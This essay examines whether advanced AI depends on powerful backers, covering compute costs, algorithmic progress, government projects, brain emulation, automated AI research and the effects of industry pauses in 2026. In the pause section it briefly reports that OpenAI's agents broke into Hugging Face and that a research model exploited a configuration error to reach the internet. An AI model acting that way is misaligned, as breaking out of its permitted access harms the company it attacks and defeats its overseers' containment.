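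Few organisations can supply compute on this scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had access to another 20 to 30 percent at the end of 2025. China has rich companies too, but Huawei's large data centre at Horinger has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. All of these companies have a strong motive to pay. According to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), they hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour.

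The first company to reach advanced AI by this route will therefore need a powerful backer or be a powerful actor itself, but it will not depend on any particular backer. This account would be wrong if models stopped improving as companies added compute. Models have not reached advanced AI yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

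### How fast the price falls for everyone else

Followers pay much less than leaders, because better algorithms and better data keep reducing the compute that a given level of ability requires. If a model costs C today and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of k every year, then a budget of B will be enough after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

years. Let C be $1 billion, roughly the price of Grok 4, and B be $1 million, which a small company or a rich enthusiast could pay. The wait depends heavily on k:

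| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost (k) | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 3 | 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6 | 3.9 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), median | 16 | 2.5 |
| The same analysis, weighted average | 60 | 1.7 |

The lowest estimate, 3, covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Later training stages have since become much more important, so this estimate is probably too low now.

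*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the results of many tests into one ability score. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, it uses three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family the same way and changed only their size. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute). Frontier models improved each year by 0.297 more than their extra compute could explain, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the estimate is 4, 5 or 20 depending on which family is used, and the uncertainty ranges from 1 to 50.

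The two highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of ability levels on a public index, it tracks the least compute that had been enough to reach that level between 2023 and 2025. The factor by which this amount fell each year ranges from 2 to almost 30,000, and some levels rest on only two or three record-setting models. A reader commented that such a wide range shows the method is unreliable, and that developers increasingly train their models to do well on tests. Leaving out two models with unusually high compute cuts the average from about 60 to 44. After weighing other studies, the author guesses 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

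Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all this evidence, calls it shoddy, and settles on a factor of about 10 a year, with a range from 2 to 50. A cost of $1 billion would take 10 years to fall to $1 million at the low end of that range and 1.8 years at the high end.

The answer also depends on what C includes. If followers had to repeat the leader's experiments as well as its final run, C might be ten times larger, which would add 2.1 years to the wait at k = 3 and 1.3 years at k = 6. They can probably skip much of that work, because publications, rumours and the leader's products reveal which ideas succeed. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than the leader does. Denain and Wu found that this share was 23 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax but only 12 percent at its rival Z.ai, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI.

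A follower who waits can reach today's frontier, but the leaders will have moved ahead by then. If they kept increasing their compute fivefold a year, after 3.9 years they would be using about 500 times as much as now. That gap matters in a competition for customers, but it matters less to who can ever build advanced AI, because the price of a given level of ability keeps falling once somebody has reached it.

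### Did the savings themselves need large computers?

Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the ability of Google's BERT model with 3 percent of the training compute. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. A follower who does this is cheap to fund only because someone else has already paid for the large model.

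Better algorithms may depend on large budgets in another way. By the estimate behind the factor of 3, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and adding published estimates for the rest still left the total below 100.

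Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing gain to the scale of computing, because a transformer's advantage over an LSTM, an older kind of network, grows with the amount of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended these trends to the scale of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would multiply efficiency by 352, a better balance between model size and training data by another 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400.

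On this evidence, the companies with the most compute gained the most from new algorithms. They were also better placed to discover new algorithms, because an idea that helps greatly at large scale can seem to make little difference, or even do harm, in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

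Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate boldly. Their largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and they apply the results at more than 10²². They also ran no experiments on better data or on the later stages of training. Epoch AI's reviewer credits better data with much of the recent gains, partly because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The finding is also a bigger problem for a hobbyist than for a small company. At Denain and Wu's prices, $1 million buys about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 30 times the amount that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. A follower with that budget can use nearly everything the leaders had learned by 2023, but it probably couldn't have made the discoveries itself.

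### Training over the internet

Volunteers could in principle replace a rich backer by pooling their computers. The difficulty is that the chips in a data centre exchange results constantly, over cables much faster than volunteers' internet connections. Google DeepMind published a partial solution, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps between exchanges, which cuts the traffic about 500-fold.

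The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so the run needed about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, followed in 2026. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run.

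Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much. That is the ratio of $1 billion to $1 million, so at the rates in the table, a network the size of Covenant-72B's would match Grok 4 after 1.7 to 6.3 years of falling costs. "Volunteers" is also a little misleading, because INTELLECT-1 ran on up to 112 Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Covenant's contributors earned cryptocurrency. Decentralised training can do without a single rich owner, but it still needs the few companies that make advanced chips. The case for it would be much stronger if such a network matched a recent frontier model without learning from that model's outputs.

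### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take charge of advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies, and that none should control anything so powerful. In his account, security and legal authority are scarcer than money. He expected the leading AI companies to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, in something like the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors.

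Aschenbrenner also forecast that the largest training cluster would need about 1 gigawatt of power around 2026, 10 gigawatts around 2028 and 100 gigawatts around 2030, when it would cost more than a trillion dollars. The site at New Carlisle matches his 2026 forecast almost exactly. But the largest site in Epoch AI's list for 2028 would have less than a quarter of the power he expected by then. Companies may join several sites together or announce larger ones, though they have little time left to build them by 2028.

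So far private money has been enough to fund AI development. The Manhattan Project cost about $40 billion in today's prices, so the four largest spenders on AI could pay for about 18 projects of that size from their 2026 capital budgets. They can spend this much because AI has ordinary customers, while the atomic bomb had only one possible buyer. But to build a single trillion-dollar cluster, companies whose investment already exceeds their cash flow might need a government to lend to them, guarantee their debts or find them electricity.

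Governments have a more certain power to obstruct. Aguirre, who wants them to prevent the development of superhuman general-purpose AI, points out that a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so a government could enforce limits on compute through them. Smuggling weakens this control a little. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a difference that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* treats as consistent with smuggling. But the gap of about $3 billion is less than the four American companies' capital spending over two days, so smuggling on this scale could equip a laboratory but hardly a data centre the size of New Carlisle.

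Companies own or rent all the sites at the top of Epoch AI's list, so no one yet builds the best models through a state-led project. Aschenbrenner's forecast would be wrong if companies reached advanced AI and kept control of it. Even if he turns out to be right, a technology that is nearly finished when a government takes it over did not need that government in order to exist.

### A cheap algorithm nobody has found

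In a June 2025 essay subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the brain, defended the old idea that a small team could build a superhuman system on modest hardware. He doubts that language models will lead to such a system. He expects the decisive step to be a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex, and thinks that turning the first, unimpressive version into a very powerful one would take little further work.

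The brain is his best evidence that such an algorithm exists. It runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than a language model. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, though he considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, matching 20 years of brain activity (about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds) would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. That would cost about $1.6 million at Denain and Wu's prices, and between $16,000 and $160 million across Carlsmith's range.

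This is the price of one successful run by somebody who already knows the algorithm. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of that a programmer would have to rediscover. A hundred failed attempts at $1.6 million each would cost $160 million, which is more than somebody working in a basement can usually afford, but well within the means of a mid-sized company.

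Thousands of well-paid researchers have not found a powerful algorithm that needs little compute, which is some evidence that none exists. Epoch AI's reviewer raises this doubt about any large gain that needs no extra compute. But researchers mostly work on what gets funded, and for a decade companies have paid them to improve one family of methods on one kind of chip. Researchers can also overlook the value of a good method for decades, as they did with backpropagation.

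The results of Gundlach and colleagues are a more specific problem for Byrnes. The most valuable change in their data, the transformer, came from a very large company and looked much less impressive at small scale. If the next such change also looks unimpressive at small scale, a small team could test the right idea on a few chips and discard it. But one transition is weak evidence about a quite different kind of algorithm, and it doesn't rule out one that works well even at small scale.

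Byrnes argues that the scarce input is an idea, which almost anyone could supply. If he is right, the first version would need powerful actors about as little as the Wrights' aeroplane needed the War Department. They would probably dominate soon afterwards, since a company with a million chips could copy the method and run it on all of them. Byrnes would be wrong if language models reached advanced AI first. Otherwise his claim is hard to refute, because people who haven't found the idea can always keep looking. A small system that learned a wide range of difficult skills from little data, without copying a larger model, would be strong evidence in his favour.

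### Copying a human brain

Whole brain emulation would not require understanding intelligence in general. Scientists would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, trace every connection, and turn the map into a program that behaves like the original. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who set out these steps in a 2008 roadmap, estimated that running the program would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second if a fairly simple model of each neuron is enough, and 10²² if the model has to include detailed electrical behaviour. About a thousand of today's best chips could manage the lower figure, so compute may not be the main obstacle.

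A complete map of a human brain is much further away. British researchers published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986. A complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, appeared in 2024 after years of work that relied heavily on American public grants. In 2025 the MICrONS project described one cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample. The project's main sponsor was IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, which had committed about $100 million.

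A 2023 report for Wellcome, the British medical charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to correct the software's mistakes. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so if the mouse map cost $10 billion, a human map would cost $12 trillion at the same price per neuron. If the price halved every two years, it would take about 20 years to fall to $10 billion. Better software could cut the human labour much faster than that, and some non-profit laboratories are using philanthropists' money to work on cheaper methods.

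Mapping may not be enough either. Nearly forty years after the worm's wiring diagram appeared, no simulation had reproduced the animal's full range of behaviour, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes. If a complete map of a fly or mouse brain also failed to yield a working simulation, progress would be limited by knowledge of neurons rather than by funding for microscopes.

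Brain emulation is the route that most clearly depends on a powerful backer, and no backer has offered close to the necessary sum. Like the nuclear-powered aircraft, it takes many years to develop and has few customers along the way. Neuroscientists want maps of mouse brains for their own research, and medical funders may pay for those, but this gives nobody a reason to pay for a human emulation. A sharp fall in the price of mapping each neuron would change this more than any plausible increase in budgets.

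### AI that does AI research

Each of these routes also needs skilled researchers, who are scarce and expensive. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, progress might speed up on any route, but people disagree about whether this could happen without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if better software alone can sustain the speedup, hardware limits will not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

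The standard model turns on one number, r, the return to research. If doubling all the research ever done makes software 2^r times as efficient, then r = 1 means that efficiency doubles too. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year and r is 2, the next three take about 8, 6 and 4 months, and ten doublings fit into 3.3 years. If r is 1, ten doublings take ten years. If r is ½, each takes twice as long as the last, and the fourth alone takes eight years. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI's reviewer.

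Two corrections would move these estimates in opposite directions. Most are based on efficiency rising only threefold a year, and a faster rate would mean a higher r. But they also include, as research progress, gains that may have come from larger training runs, as in the results of Gundlach and colleagues, and automated researchers could not make those gains without new chips. The reviewer thinks this bottleneck is probably strong enough to prevent an explosion, but puts a 15 percent chance on something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in a year. The bottleneck would matter less if most progress came from better training data, which AI systems might produce in large amounts.

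Whether or not an explosion follows, automated research seems likely to strengthen whoever controls the compute. Human researchers need only a salary and can leave for a rival. AlexNet's creators, for example, could choose among four bidders. An AI researcher needs chips for as long as it works, so a company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI researchers and test ten times as many ideas. Experiments already use most of the research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and cheap AI researchers would make chips scarcer by producing more ideas to test.

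A company can control compute without owning it. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to Musk's SpaceXAI. As long as skilled people are the scarce input, a company without data centres can rent one and still lead. If chips became the scarce input, their owner would have more reason to raise the rent or keep them for its own research, which would make backers harder to replace than they are now. But software spreads through publications and products, which works against such concentration, and the efficiency gains that automated researchers found would eventually reduce followers' costs too.

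AI already contributes to some research. According to Epoch AI, a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using it in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because testing an idea rarely takes a large computer. AI research itself would be a better test. If companies automated most of their research and the yearly efficiency gain hardly changed, the compute bottleneck would be real. If, after such automation, a small laboratory with a few thousand rented chips overtook a company with a million, compute would matter less than it now appears to.

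The table sets the routes side by side, with followers in a separate row because their needs differ so much from the leaders'.

| Route | Scarce input | Who can supply it | Evidence in late 2026 | What would count against it | Does it need a powerful backer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models: leaders | Chips and electricity | A few very large companies, perhaps two governments | Sites of about 1 gigawatt, $720–740 billion of investment by four companies, models that still fall short of an employee | More compute stops improving models | Yes, but several could replace one another |
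| Larger models: followers | The leaders' methods and outputs | Thousands of companies, or networks of volunteers | Costs fall perhaps 2- to 50-fold a year, decentralised runs about a thousandth of Grok 4 | Costs stop falling when there is no leader to copy | Not directly, but somebody else's backer paid first |
| Government project | Security and legal authority | The United States, perhaps China | Companies still build and fund the largest sites | Companies reach advanced AI and keep control of it | Yes, by definition |
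| Cheap algorithm | An idea | Almost anyone | The brain's efficiency, but no working example | Language models get there first | Not for the first version |
| Brain emulation | Maps of brains, and knowledge of how neurons work | Governments and large charities | One cubic millimetre of mouse brain | A complete map fails to yield a working copy | Yes, and none has come forward |
| Automated AI research | Compute for AI researchers and their experiments | Whoever controls the most chips | Substantial help in some mathematics, no model yet up to an employee's standard | Automation hardly changes the rate of progress | Probably, and more than today |

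## Would advanced AI arrive if its present backers stopped?

The companies that build the largest AI models could probably replace one another, so many people in the industry conclude that advanced AI will arrive whatever any one company decides. In 2026 some of these companies paused part of their own work and asked governments to limit the rest. The pauses were short, but they give some idea of how rivals respond when one company holds back.

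### The case for yes

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of technology. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. In their view, bans can delay a technology but not prevent it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for someone else to bring it about.

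Part of their evidence is that different people have invented the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other's work. Societies with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs, much like the Spanish, had irrigation, street grids, currency, taxes and a standing army, despite more than 10,000 years of separate development. Barnett and his co-authors think AI fits this pattern. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

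The rest of their case is about competition. Governments can easily restrict nuclear power, because coal and gas do nearly the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning looks like an exception because a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage. Advanced AI would bring advantages quickly and in almost every industry, so a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

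Competition is the stronger reason to expect advanced AI even if its present backers stopped. It requires one capable actor to continue and the others to fear falling behind, but nobody has to want advanced AI for its own sake or even think it safe. This is Dafoe's mechanism applied to a technology that everyone can use. Multiple invention is weaker evidence because rival inventors often share a backer. GPT-4 followed soon after the necessary chips became available, but OpenAI had Microsoft's money, so the short gap doesn't show how soon anyone would have built a similar model without such a backer.

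### Replies to the claim of inevitability

The start-up founder Luke Drago replies to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He accepts that inventions build on earlier ones and that competition is powerful, but he thinks people can still choose which technologies come first. The Aztecs made wheeled toys but not carts, although handcarts would have been useful to them. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. Drago wants developers to do the same for AI that assists workers, so that it becomes competitive before other companies build AI that replaces workers.

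Renewable energy is a good precedent for steering a technology's development, since subsidies created a substitute that could eventually survive without them, but it is a poor precedent for stopping that development. Even if AI assistants were widespread, companies would still have a reason to replace the workers who use them, and Drago leaves open whether the assistants could keep up with AI built to replace workers.

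His other main example is AI itself. Google chose to publish its research on the transformer, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars promised by donors who expected no return. Drago believes such choices brought general AI decades closer, and he notes that experts' forecasts of its arrival have shortened tenfold since 2020. The shorter forecasts show that the experts were surprised, but we can't infer from them what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer secret. Still, he is probably right that these decisions affected the timing, and Barnett and colleagues have no evidence that they didn't.

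Drago also objects that the Mechanize theory can never be proven wrong, because whenever people give up a technology, the theory's defenders can say that the technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. This is a fair criticism of their explanation of cloning. But the theory also predicts that no group of governments able to build advanced AI will refuse to build it for long, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

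Three months before the Mechanize essay, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025) that people have restrained tempting technologies before. Besides cloning and nuclear power, he cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Chemical companies developed substitutes for those chemicals, so the treaty does little to rebut Barnett and colleagues.

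Nuclear weapons are a harder case, and both sides cite them as evidence. Lovely points out that many weapons programmes were abandoned and that there are less than 20 percent as many warheads as in 1986. Treaties and diplomatic pressure helped keep the number of nuclear states small, but they did not stop determined states such as North Korea. If advanced AI would transform the world as soon as one country had it, limiting how many countries had it would not be enough. Lovely's more relevant evidence is a quotation from the historian Philip Zelikow, who is unsure when, or even whether, anyone would have built the first bomb if the United States had not done so during the war.

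Lovely accepts that somebody may eventually build human-level AI. He thinks it matters a great deal whether this takes 5, 20 or 100 years, and that people have more control over the timing than the industry admits. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay is possible but think it would be bad, because they expect automation to bring enormous benefits. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether delay is desirable.

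The AI Now Institute considers who gains from talk of inevitability. It argues that if people believe another company will build general AI whenever one declines to, investors keep paying for data centres and governments have an excuse not to regulate. Drago adds that Mechanize was trying to recruit engineers. He and Lovely both ask why anyone would bother to argue for something that is bound to happen.

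Mechanize's founders have an interest in their forecast, since they want automation to come sooner and expect companies that prepare for it to do better. That doesn't make the forecast false, because people can profit from an accurate one. Self-interest is also too easy to find to be good evidence against a claim. When AI companies asked for regulation in 2026, critics attributed that to self-interest too.

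### A disagreement about history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes like this one are mostly about history rather than technology. It compares people who expect AI to transform society with sceptics, and finds that three questions divide the two groups: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anybody can forecast technology, and whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall. The answer to the third depends on whether new ideas come faster than the bottlenecks that obstruct them.

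The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis show how little shared data can settle. Kurzweil used Modis's data to argue that technology advances exponentially. Modis thinks the same data show the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. On a simple S-curve with a ceiling of K, the growth rate at level x is

r(1 − x/K)

where r is the rate at the start. At 5 percent of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 5 percent, so early data can hardly reveal where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Modis's method has failed too. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent, but it has since passed 90 percent in the United States.

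AI has become so much more capable since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 that their question about non-biological intelligence matters less in practice. Their main point still holds for the effect of a halt, since no test of a model's abilities can show whether a Chinese company would take over development if American companies stopped.

They also warn that a belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that hold it will race to be first. Suppose a company assigns a value of 4 to everyone stopping, 3 to racing while its rival stops, 2 to everyone racing, and 0 to stopping while its rival races. If it thinks the rival will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so it does better to stop only if p is above two thirds. With five rivals, any of whom could spoil the pause, it would have to be about 92 percent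 sure that each one would stop. An essay that persuades companies that their rivals will never stop therefore makes a pause less likely, even if all of them would prefer one.

These numbers rest on the assumption that the company would rather see everyone stop than win the race alone. If winning alone were worth 5, the company would race whatever it expected its rivals to do, and only an outside authority could stop it.

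Companies can also encourage a race without intending to. Anthropic says it tries to lead the industry in safe practices so that others will copy them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too.

### What rivals did during the pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Yet from February to June it withheld a model called Mythos. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is the clearest sign of rivals gaining ground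 while one company waited, although Anthropic was withholding a model rather than suspending its research.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training that summer. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the lull to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake. But the companies had no formal agreement, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August.

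In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks later, after OpenAI had blocked internet access and repaired flaws that its own agents had found. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, around the time the pause began. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that safety concerns had also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

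In the same months, some people in the industry called for a general slowdown. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, and President Trump said that the United States would not slow down.

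On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also kept selling new models, including two released on 9 November.

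There are no reports that any rival stopped in response to one of these pauses. That fits the competitive argument, but the releases are weak evidence of how rivals would respond to a longer halt. A company that releases a model in November has usually been working on it for months, and a two-week pause is too short for a competitor to build a data centre. Rivals carried on with their existing work, and nobody knows whether they would have sped up if a pause had lasted longer.

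Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a pause slows a company down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so its plans probably did change. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), its smaller-scale research continued, which should recover some of the lost time. OpenAI has proposed that companies publish how well their models predict text after pretraining. If reported honestly, these results would give everyone a rough measure of how fast each company was advancing.

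Amodei no longer relies on voluntary restraint. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six generations of models a year, each built with the help of the one before. It would slow development most if automated research could otherwise shorten the time between generations to a few weeks.

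OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may be, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a British call for a global pact. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted at the start of December that Congress had still passed no law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can afford its costs and start-ups cannot. Sacks may be right about who could afford the rules, but that doesn't show whether the rules would slow the leading companies.

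### If one company stopped

Amodei writes in his November essay that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If one stopped for good, another would probably reach the same point within those few months. Even a company with an unusually long lead, as Anthropic says it had with Mythos, could delay progress at the frontier by little more than that lead, unless its rivals had been depending on it for ideas.

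If one AI company stopped, its rivals might speed up. They could hire its researchers, and the owners of the data centres it rented could find new tenants. Similarly, after China banned Bitcoin mining, miners still operating elsewhere earned more.

Researchers would have more influence if they refused to move. Drago thinks talent is the scarcest input in AI, citing Meta's offer of a billion dollars to one researcher. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models, according to Ya Libnan. A few resignations would change little, but a refusal by most of the leading researchers at several companies could slow the whole field.

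### If every American company stopped

If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would lead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. These gaps don't establish that an American halt would delay advanced AI by four months to a year.

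That conclusion assumes that AI developers who follow the leaders could progress just as fast without them. Followers can learn from the leaders which methods work, and can train their own models on the leaders' outputs.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the leaders would reach advanced AI in T months, and that the followers are L months behind but keep up while they have someone to copy. If the leaders stop today, the followers need L months to catch up. After that they advance at a fraction s of the leaders' former speed, so they reach advanced AI after L + T/s months. The halt delays its arrival by

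L + T/s − T

months. If L is 4 and the leaders were three years away, which is an invented figure, the delay is:

| Followers' speed without a leader (s) | Delay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months |
| 75% | 1 year 4 months |
| 50% | 3 years 4 months |
| 25% | 9 years 4 months |

Every row of the table is compatible with a lag of four months, so the lag cannot show which row is right.

Chinese developers make advances of their own. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its method for training a model to reason step by step, and researchers in other countries copied it. An estimate that Chinese developers would make no progress without American companies is therefore much too low. But Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, as MiniMax did with Claude according to Anthropic, and they would lose that help if American companies stopped developing AI.

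### Chips as a chokepoint

China would probably advance more slowly on its own, mainly because it is short of chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those used for AI. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. The Dutch government has refused to let ASML export its most advanced machines there.

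Nvidia responded to the American rules by selling China the H800, a chip with connections slow enough to stay within the limits. The United States restricted that chip too a year later. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls affected him but had not prevented his company from building a good model.

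Export controls seem to have held back China's data centres more than its models. Huawei's site at Horinger has far less computing capacity than the largest American sites, yet China's best models are only months behind. China may be keeping up by copying, which takes far fewer chips than leading. In that case, its progress would slow considerably once it took the lead. Alternatively, good researchers may be able to make up for most of the missing chips, in which case an American halt would delay advanced AI only a little. Both explanations are probably partly true, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

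A chokepoint also works only while the government that controls it wants to use it. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much better chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. If American AI companies stopped buying chips, Nvidia would lose most of its customers and have a strong reason to press for more sales abroad. An American halt would achieve far less if China could buy the chips American companies no longer wanted.

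### If the United States and China both stopped

The four-month lag does not apply here, because most developers of the best open-weight models would also have stopped. Nobody can recall the models they had already published, so people elsewhere could keep adapting them. But no company in any other country has comparable computing power. To get it, companies there would need large numbers of new chips, and the United States could block most of the supply with help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

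Lovely suggests that governments could make cloud providers halt large training runs that break the rules. The rules might exempt start-ups by applying only to developers who can spend more than $100 million on a single run. A fixed threshold would not work for long, however. If costs kept falling three- to tenfold a year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 million within about one to two years. Costs would probably fall more slowly during a halt, because the leading developers have done much of the work that reduces them. Governments would still have to keep lowering the threshold or restrict the number of chips that anyone could buy. Even then, someone might find an algorithm that needed few chips.

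Each government would also have to believe that the other was not continuing in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A data centre that draws a gigawatt is much harder to hide than a weapons laboratory disguised as a vaccine facility. Satellite images can show where such a site is, but not whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the buildings or to records from the chips.

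If both governments maintained such a halt, it would probably delay advanced AI by years rather than months. Barnett and colleagues would expect one of them to abandon the halt first, because being the only country with advanced AI would be such a large advantage. That fear is reasonable, but the outcome is less certain than they suggest. A government that expected to lose control of the technology would gain much less by building it first, and the heads of the leading American companies now say openly that such a loss of control is possible.
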